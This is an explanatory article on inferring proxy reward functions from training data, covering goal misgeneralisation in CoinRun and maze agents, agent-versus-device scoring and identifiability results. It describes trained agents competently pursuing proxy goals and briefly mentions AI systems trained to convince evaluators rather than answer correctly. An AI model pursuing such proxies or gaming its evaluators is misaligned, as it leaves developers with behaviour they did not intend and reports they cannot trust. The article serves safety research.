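# Inferring plausible proxy reward functions from training data, and how to test the inference

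## Why one set of training data fits many reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical score. At every step the agent is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, which leads, sometimes partly by chance, to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … give a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

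Writing a reward function by hand is hard for most real tasks, so researchers often infer one from data, a practice called *reward learning*. The most direct kind of data is reward labels, which assign numbers to particular states, such as 1 to one state and 0 to another. Demonstrations are records of an expert doing the task, and inferring a reward from them is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Comparisons record which of two stretches of behaviour a person judged to be better.

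Training data seldom single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, more demonstrations from that expert will never distinguish them. *Identifiability* is the technical term for how far unlimited data would determine the reward function.

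The *intended reward* is the function the designers want the agent to pursue. *Training states* are those with labels, demonstrations or comparisons in the training data, and all others are *unseen states*. A *proxy reward* agrees with the intended reward on the training states but differs from it on some unseen states.

### A corridor with five cells

For example, an agent could be trained in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin in one of them. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. A run ends when it enters the coin's cell or cell 5, at the right-hand wall. The coin is in cell 5 throughout training. Early on, the agent wanders enough to visit all five cells, so the training data contain a reward label for each.

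A state here is a pair (x, k): the agent's cell and the coin's cell. Two reward functions suggest themselves, each paying out on arrival in a state:

- "Reach the coin": C(x, k) = 1 if x = k, and 0 otherwise.
- "Reach the right wall": W(x, k) = 1 if x = 5, and 0 otherwise.

The designers intend C. The table shows the values of both functions, first with the coin in its training position and then with the coin in cell 2.

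| | Agent in 1 | Agent in 2 | Agent in 3 | Agent in 4 | Agent in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in 5, reward C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin in 5, reward W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin in 2, reward C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin in 2, reward W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows are identical, so W is a proxy reward for C. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy in training is also the same under both functions, which is to walk right. With γ = 0.9, two steps right from cell 3 bring rewards of 0 and then 1, a return of 0.9 under either function. A detour through cell 2 delays the reward of 1 by two steps and lowers the return to 0.9³, about 0.73.

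If the coin is moved to cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3 again, one step left earns 1 under C and walking right earns nothing. Under W, one step left earns nothing, since the run ends at the coin, and two steps right earn 0.9. The best policy under each function therefore earns zero under the other. This makes the corridor with the coin in cell 2 a *distinguishing environment*, one where two reward functions that agreed in training reward different behaviour. The starting cell matters as much as the coin's position. From cell 1, the coin lies between the agent and the wall, so an observer who saw the agent step right would learn little about where it was heading.

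The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game. Experimenters trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and found that the agents still ran to the right when the coin was moved. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) note in *CoinRun* that the coin reward and the right-side reward are also equal on the game's training levels, so they share the same optimal policies.

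C and W are also only two of the very many functions that fit the training data. There are 25 pairs (x, k), and training fixes the reward at five of them. A function can take any values on the other twenty and still match every label.

### Two meanings of "fits the data"

So far, "fits" has meant that a reward function gives the same numbers as the labels on every training state. This is the natural test when the data are labels, but demonstrations have no numbers to match. In IRL, a reward function fits if the behaviour in the data is optimal for it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works with the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal.

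W passes both tests, but a function that gives zero reward everywhere passes only the behaviour test. Every policy gets zero reward under it, so walking right is as good as any other policy, but the function gives 0 in cell 5, where the label is 1. Amin and Singh note more generally that a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. In the corridor the constant has to be zero because runs end there, so a reward of 1 per step would make it worthwhile to wander and never finish.

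A function that gives a reward of 10 for the coin instead of 1 also fails to match the reward values but matches the behaviour. This mismatch is harmless because multiplying a reward by a positive constant only changes its units, and an agent that pursues the multiplied version will still go for the coin wherever it is. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome in the application at hand.

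A reward function can also match every label even though the observed behaviour is far from optimal for it. Suppose the labels come only from runs straight from cell 3 to the wall, so they cover cells 4 and 5 and nothing to the left. A function that agrees with C, except that it gives a reward of 10 for entering cell 1, matches every label. But under this function, two steps left from cell 3 bring a return of at least 9, compared with 0.9 for two steps right. This mismatch cannot arise if the labels cover every state the agent can reach in training and the observed behaviour is optimal for the intended reward.

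That last condition is easy to overlook. If a human demonstrator takes one unnecessary step left before going for the coin, the demonstration is not optimal for C, and a strict test of behaviour rejects C even though it is the reward the demonstrator had in mind.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) offer a useful definition between the two in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same *set* of optimal policies under every training condition. The definition excludes the all-zero reward, a trivial explanation of the data, because many policies that are optimal under it are not optimal under C. But C and W still meet the definition, as does the function that gives a reward of 10, so the troublesome ambiguity between C and W remains.

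The *compatible set* is the set of all reward functions that fit the training data. As the corridor example shows, which functions belong to it depends on the test of fit. An inference method usually returns only a small part of this set, called the *candidate set*. When a method "recovers the rewards consistent with the data", a reader needs to know which kind of consistency it checks, because a list of functions tested only on behaviour may include some that no designer would recognise as the task.

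### Goal misgeneralisation

Nothing so far forces an agent to pick the wrong reward. When an agent does pick the wrong one, and competently pursues it in new situations, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the reward the trained agent appears to maximise, judging by its behaviour. If an agent walks briskly to the wall while the coin lies in cell 2, its intended objective is C and its behavioural objective appears to be W.

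The same walk would also fit a reward for stepping right or a reward for keeping away from coins, so behaviour in one new environment narrows down the behavioural objective but doesn't determine it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) likewise allows that several goals may be consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting, and its definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

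Incompetence is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that moved back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever would earn nothing, but it would not be pursuing any goal. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward at every step. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

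Langosco and colleagues build the distinction into their formal definition. They compare two explanations of the agent's path through the new environment. Either an agent optimising some reward produced it, or an unoptimised device did. If the path is more probable on average under the first explanation and the intended reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. Shah and colleagues also require the model to have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The corridor agent meets this condition because it can step left.

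A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback during training is correct but the model learns the wrong goal from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal that a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. Its example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

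In the corridor, if a careless designer wants the agent to reach the coin but writes down W, the labels with the coin in cell 5 are the same as if the designer had written C. An agent that then goes to the wall has learned exactly what the designer wrote, but the same agent would have misgeneralised if the designer had written C. The difference lies in the values the designer's function gives on unseen states, which the training data don't include.

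The existence of a proxy does not by itself show that an agent will misgeneralise. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training procedure may output any agent that is fully capable on the training conditions, and the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, then the procedure may output an agent that misgeneralises. The lemma gives no probability for this outcome, and a real training procedure is more likely to produce some of these agents than others. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions, a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that later diverges from the intended reward, and they stress that these are not sufficient. They expect the outcome to depend mostly on the *inductive biases* of the model and the algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution that training finds most easily. Predicting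 what a particular agent will do therefore requires knowing which of the reward functions that fit the training data its learner favours.

### Armstrong's request for an algorithm

In the corridor example, a person who knew about coins and walls wrote down both rewards at the start. In late 2021 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asked for an algorithm that would not need this help. His request grew out of a larger project on what he calls model splintering. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he uses the term for cases where the features or concepts underlying a goal break down, as the concept of the ether did in physics.

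Stuart Armstrong's post *Immobile AI makes a move* (17 September 2021) already contains the idea. It describes an agent fixed in one spot and rewarded for using a laser to move black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view. The agent can then walk around but gets no further information about its reward. It could return to its spot and continue as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube moves down and to the right in its view. Turning its head would satisfy the old reward as written without moving the cube anywhere useful. Armstrong wanted the agent to generate candidate reward functions for both behaviors, perhaps with a bonus for making them very different.

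On 3 December, Stuart Armstrong followed with a call for references, *$100/$50 rewards for good references* (2021). It asks for a neural-network design that would come up with both CoinRun rewards, one for the coin and one for moving right, from the game data alone and with no prior knowledge of the game. Two independent policies would also do, and one could test them by putting the coin in the middle of the level. Armstrong rules out two easier methods: Bayesian updating on a long list of reward functions until only those two remain, which he calls trivially easy, and IRL that starts from a list of features including the coin and the right-hand side. In both, a person has already identified moving right as a candidate reward, which is the step Armstrong wants a machine to do. GreaterWrong (2021), a site that mirrors the forum, lists a further post under 8 December, *Finding the multiple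 ground truths of CoinRun and image classification*. Image classification poses the same problem, since a program that has learned to tell huskies from lions may be relying on white versus brown.

Oliver Daniels, whose reply to the call won the $100 for the best reference, pointed to earlier work that trains several reward models side by side and asks a person for more feedback where they disagree. Daniels doubted that the models would be diverse enough, which is the main difficulty. A coin model and a wall model make the same predictions on all the training data, so comparing their predictions there can't distinguish them. In the corridor, ten networks could all learn W, and their errors on the labels wouldn't show that C was missing. Daniels suggested comparing the networks' internal representations instead.

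This raises three questions. The first is how much labels, demonstrations or comparisons can determine about the reward, and what they leave open however many there are. The second is how to generate candidate rewards that the data doesn't rule out, and how to weigh them, given that a learner will favour some over others. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the weighing as a forecasting problem, where the aim is to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from knowledge of its training pipeline. The third is how to check a set of candidates before anyone deploys the agent. In the corridor, moving one coin was enough, but only because the two rewards to be separated were already known.

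## CoinRun and the maze tests: which proxies trained agents followed

Moving the coin in the five-cell corridor separates "reach the coin" from "reach the right wall". In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of test on trained neural networks in several small video games. They later extended the paper and retitled it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author.

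The games come from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates each level and the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Because the levels keep changing, memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. Most agents were trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

In CoinRun, enemies and obstacles stand between the agent and the coin. When the team moved the coin to a random but reachable spot, the agent still handled the obstacles well on its way to the right-hand end, but it generally got the coin only by accidentally running into it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later trained their own CoinRun agents and found signs that the agents' internal state does not represent the coin at all.

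The team then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Moving it in 2% of levels prevented about two-thirds of these failures.

About 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels (2%) were altered, and in many of them the agent could run to the right-hand end without earning anything. A reward for reaching that end therefore no longer fits the training data, but it still describes some of the agents' runs better than the coin reward does. An inference method that rejects every reward contradicted by even one label would have rejected this one. Training a network is less strict, and the share of altered levels needed to dislodge a proxy roughly measures how strongly the learner favours it.

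### Cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

A study of a related network complicates the simple proxy that result suggests. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region at the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

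The same network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese is. The straight-line distance from the fork helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Neither goal alone describes this behaviour well, so a reward function that fits it would have to trade off reaching the cheese against reaching the corner.

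Halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, and Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of them track where the cheese is. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze.

In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, so position could not serve as a proxy. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), following colour rather than shape. Koch and colleagues had seen the same tendency in the first version of the experiment, where an agent trained on a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Whether this counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, which can't be determined from the training labels.

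The last game, keys and chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

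Suppose a training level has 3 keys and 6 chests. An agent that opens as many chests as it can will use all its keys, so counting keys and counting opened chests both give a total of 3. With 6 keys and 3 chests, the totals are 6 for keys and 3 for chests. But the two rewards differed at individual steps even in training, because picking up a key earned 0. A reward for keys is therefore not a proxy in the strict sense, and a search restricted to rewards that match all the labels would not find it.

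Koch and colleagues expected agents to favour a proxy that is simpler than the intended reward, gives reward more often or is easier to predict. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an informal write-up of a summer-school discussion, offers a possible reason why agents would favour simpler proxies. A simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. The post has no experiments to support this, and it leaves open what counts as simple for a network that reads pixels, which turned out to matter a good deal for the yellow line.

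### What "yellow" was to the maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first re-ran the yellow-line experiment and found a flaw in it. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent sees it. This erased the line completely in about half of the levels they sampled, but erased the gem in only about 20%. An agent that walks to the gem when the line is invisible hasn't chosen colour over shape, so the 89% is weaker evidence than it looks.

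They built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million runs. The original result held up, and most agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

Then they replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. The same training procedure therefore appears to produce some agents that follow shape and others that follow colour.

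Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each pixel is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high red plus high green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red numbers or only the green numbers, and nothing in training favours either. A pure green line doesn't show up in the red numbers, so an agent that relies on them will go to the gem, while one that relies on the green numbers can see the line.

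To check this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a green line and a red line. Roughly half preferred each. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because a red line doesn't show up in the image's green channel. They mostly did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

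That leaves a lot unexplained. One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour. Agents trained on a red line should have had only one set of numbers to learn from, yet about half preferred a yellow line and half a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so an experimenter who trained ten agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

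A person listing candidate rewards for this task would probably have included "yellow things" and "lines" but not "things that are bright in the red channel", although the last predicts more of what the agents did. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, shape usually affects generalisation more than colour does.

### The permeable wall

Different seeds can give different proxies, but Langosco and colleagues found two proxies inside a single trained system. Their agents are actor-critic networks, which have two outputs. The actor alone chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state, and training uses these estimates to update the actor.

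The team first averaged the critic's estimates over 950 CoinRun images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to predict reward from the end wall.

The actor's behaviour in ordinary levels fits the critic's proxy, but it also fits "move right", because the wall stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. If the actor were following the critic's proxy, it would stop at the wall or turn back after passing it. Instead, it ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. They call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

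Anyone inferring this agent's proxy therefore has to say what the proxy is meant to predict, because "move right" predicts the agent's steps while "reach the wall" predicts its value estimates. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it stops at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The critic's proxy could still matter if training resumed, since the critic's estimates would again influence the actor's updates.

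### Agents and devices

"Move right" is so simple that it may not be a goal at all. A fixed rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same runs without any reward in the description. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues base their definition on the comparison of agents with devices in *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018). A device in this sense is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, and any system can be described as either an agent or a device.

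Take a path τ, meaning a record of everything the system saw and did. The calculation starts with a list of possible rewards R and a prior η(R), which is the weight each one gets before anyone looks at the path. For each R one works out how probable the path would be if a roughly competent agent were pursuing R. The weighted sum is the agent mixture:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

The device mixture is the same sum over a list of fixed rules d:

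p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues gloss these as the probability of the path given that the policy is goal-directed, and given that it is not. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The same quantities give a posterior over behavioural objectives, which is the part relevant to inferring proxies. If the system is an agent, the probability that it is pursuing R given τ is η(R) · p(τ | R) / p_agt(τ).

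"Roughly competent" also needs a definition. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are A actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the agent takes the best one in T⁺ of T steps. The average is then

p(τ | R) = (1/(A − 1))^(T − T⁺) / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)),

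where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T.

In a small example using the corridor, the coin is in cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3, with two extra actions, up and down, that do nothing. The agent takes two steps right, to the wall. Under the wall reward W, both steps are best, so the path has probability 1/3. Under the coin reward C, both are mistakes, so the probability is (1/3)² · 1/3 = 1/27. If W and C are the only rewards on the list and have equal weight, the posterior for W is 0.9 and the agent mixture is 5/27, or about 0.19. For the devices, each of the four actions has probability 1/4 in a new situation. Both steps are in new situations, since the first has no previous move, so the device mixture is 1/16, or about 0.06. The probability that this is an agent is about 0.75.

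Longer paths distinguish the two descriptions much more clearly. In a gridworld with four coloured balloons as the possible goals, Orseau and colleagues considered a system that runs in circles for 25 steps. The device description made this path hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent description did. For a system that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favoured by a factor of about 900. Both descriptions fitted a path of 100 random moves badly, but the device description was more likely, with a probability of 0.92.

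Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path in a 20×20 gridworld. They gave equal weight to every reward function on their list, which had one for each accessible square, equal to 1 on that square and 0 everywhere else, and one for the true goal, which can move from run to run. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent given path) |
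|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method identifies the wandering path as incompetent. It gives the second and fourth paths the same score, as it should, since both are competent. The second differs from the fourth because it earns little of the intended reward, which is the other half of the definition of goal misgeneralisation. Scripts that imitate the three ways of generalising produced the paths, without any trained network. The table therefore tests the formula in a case where the experimenters knew the answer and had included it in the list.

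### What the formula has to be told

Langosco and colleagues concede that their definition has practical limits, because a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the split into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because a system made up of several agents fits neither description.

The choice of prior can change the verdict even when the agent's path stays the same. In the corridor example, suppose someone adds 18 more rewards under which stepping left is the only best action, and gives all 20 equal weight. The agent mixture drops from 0.19 to 0.05, the probability of an agent from 0.75 to 0.45, and the posterior for W from 0.9 to 0.32. The added rewards explain the path badly, but they take prior weight away from the one that explains it well.

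Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device also depends on which kinds of agent are on the list. Orseau and colleagues describe a system that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The agent description fits this behavior far better than the device description if agents may change goals along the way, and far worse if they may not. Langosco and colleagues didn't allow for changes of goal.

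Someone has to compute the best policy for every reward on the list before scoring any path. This is easy for 400 squares, but CoinRun has a vast number of possible screens, and nobody has a finite list of the rewards an agent might learn from them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out another gap: the definition formalizes goal-directedness but doesn't specify what counts as "low reward". In CoinRun, the answer depends on the comparison. A standard agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that only moves right. For their own purposes, Marklund and colleagues propose, as one option, comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In CoinRun that baseline is zero, because nobody collects the coin without a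 player, so even the agent that runs past coins does well by that standard.

I think the most serious objection is that the method can only find rewards that someone has already written down. Assigning one reward to each square can't express "move right", "collect keys" or "go to whatever is bright in the red channel", which are the proxies found in the experiments. If the right reward is missing, the method still spreads a total probability of 1 over the wrong ones, or it mistakes a competent agent for a device. The method also relies on knowing how an agent with a given reward would act, including what mistakes it would make.

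One way around this is to put the learner in an environment with other agents and measure how much it changes what they can achieve, instead of testing whether it is competent at something. This still requires a list of rewards, but they are rewards for the other agents, and a roughly right list may be good enough. The drawback is that such a measure could show that a learner has a large effect on others without showing which proxy it is following.

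## What demonstrations, comparisons and reward labels can identify

The agent-and-device calculation can only compare rewards already listed. Training data could make the listing easier by ruling out every reward function that doesn't fit them. The kind of data determines how many reward functions remain, and whether the differences between those matter depends on where people later use the reward.

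Amin and Singh give two reasons why demonstrations leave a reward undetermined. One, which they call *representational* unidentifiability, is mostly a matter of notation, and they compare it to counting in dollars or in cents. In their setting, a reward is one number per state, and two rewards are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions do and whatever the discount factor is. Two rewards are equivalent exactly when you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding the same amount to every state. For four states, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent because subtracting 1 from each number in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second.

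The other reason, *experimental* unidentifiability, is that the agent acted in an environment where different reward functions lead to the same behavior. In their example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square y may also carry a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y only when it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y must carry some reward.

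Only experimental unidentifiability produces proxies, because a harmful proxy must lead to different behaviour from the intended reward in some situation, and behaviourally equivalent rewards never do. No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, even though it isn't equivalent to the intended reward. But a constant reward is a poor explanation of competent misbehaviour, because it gives an agent no reason to do anything in particular.

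If experimenters could freely change where each action leads, they would need few experiments to infer the reward function. Amin and Singh first pair up the states. In each state, one action stays put and the other jumps to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment covers all the pairs and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. Every other state then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment halves the range that could contain the indifference point, for all the states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes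 about 21 experiments.

Real experimenters have less freedom. In simulations, they could only add walls to 10×10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For the best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. For repeated experiments, the two researchers propose a greedy rule that chooses the next maze so that even the least informative response rules out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy while needing only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

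Most IRL research has used data from one fixed environment, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even the work with several environments aimed to mimic the demonstrator in those environments, not to generalise to new tasks. Choosing the environments removes the need to list candidate rewards, but someone still has to list the states and get the demonstrator to act in each new environment. In CoinRun, they would already have to suspect that the coin's position is worth varying.

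### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues describe the ambiguity more generally. They treat a data source as a function f from a reward function to the data it would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy under R, and for comparisons it is the pattern of preferences between runs. If R* is the intended reward, a learner with unlimited data can determine f(R*) and settles on some R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). The *invariance partition* of f groups together all reward functions that give the same data. The compatible set is the group that contains R*, and no algorithm can narrow it further without extra assumptions.

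Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what people want to compute from the reward, g(R), such as the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. In the five-cell corridor, "reach the coin" (C) and "reach the right wall" (W) are in the same block when all the demonstrations have the coin in cell 5. This is harmless if g is the best policy with the coin in cell 5, but not if g is the best policy with the coin in cell 2, where C and W have different best policies.

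The most important harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent can stay in its current state or switch between two states, A and B, at every step, forever. The original reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in B and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −100.

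| Step | Original reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B to A | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The shaped reward ranks policies the same way as the original, even though its large penalty for entering B and large reward for leaving it make it look like a different task. An agent that starts in A, goes to B and stays there gets 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under the original reward, and −90 + 0.9 × 11 + 0.81 × 11 + … = −90 + 99 = 9 under the shaped one. Switching between the two states forever earns 0 under both. The ranking is preserved because the potentials of successive states cancel along any run, so shaping changes every return from a given starting state by the same amount.

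Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the ranking. Skalse and colleagues describe another change that preserves it, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 are interchangeable with rewards of 2 and 0.

The table below gives their main results for unlimited data. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage, its value minus that of the best action. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is, and the learner is assumed to know it. An impossible step is one that the environment's rules exclude, and an unreachable step is one that cannot occur in any run from the usual starting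 states.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
| Boltzmann-rational policy in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Runs by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | The same, plus any reward on unreachable steps |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in starting states, plus any reward on unreachable steps |
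| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, plus any reward on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, down to single steps | Any reward on impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of the same fragments | At least positive scaling and any reward on impossible steps |

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, and a noisy judge reveals more than an infallible one, because the errors depend on the reward. In the model of noisy comparisons, a judge prefers run 2 to run 1 with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. With β = 1, a run that wins 73% of the time has a return higher by 1, and a run that wins 88% of the time has a return higher by 2. An infallible judge would choose the better run every time in both cases, which reveals only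 the order of the returns. Order alone doesn't determine which gambles are better. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as 0, 9 and 10, but the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the other two only under the second set. The noisy judge's advantage depends on the errors following this exact formula and on the judge seeing each pair many times, and few human judges would satisfy either condition.

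Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change. The proxies in the corridor come from the ambiguity about unreachable steps. With the coin always in cell 5, no training run contains a step with the coin in cell 2, so the reward for that step can be anything. Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid this problem, but only because they cover every possible fragment, including ones that start with the coin in cell 2. To collect those comparisons, someone has to show the judge that situation, which makes it part of the training data.

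### Using a learned reward somewhere new

Skalse and colleagues note that if training and deployment reach very different states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias. The corridor is an example. Their transfer theorem shows that the same can happen when the states stay the same and only the effects of actions change.

Let τ₁(s, a) be the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s during training, and τ₂(s, a) the probabilities in deployment. For any reward R₁ and any function L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, but whose average under τ₂ is L(s, a) for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

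The proof solves two equations for each such state and action. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each in training, and R₁ gives a reward of 1 for either. In deployment the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the target average reward is −10. The new rewards, x for X and y for Y, must satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = −10, which gives x = −54 and y = 56. A solution exists whenever the two sets of probabilities differ.

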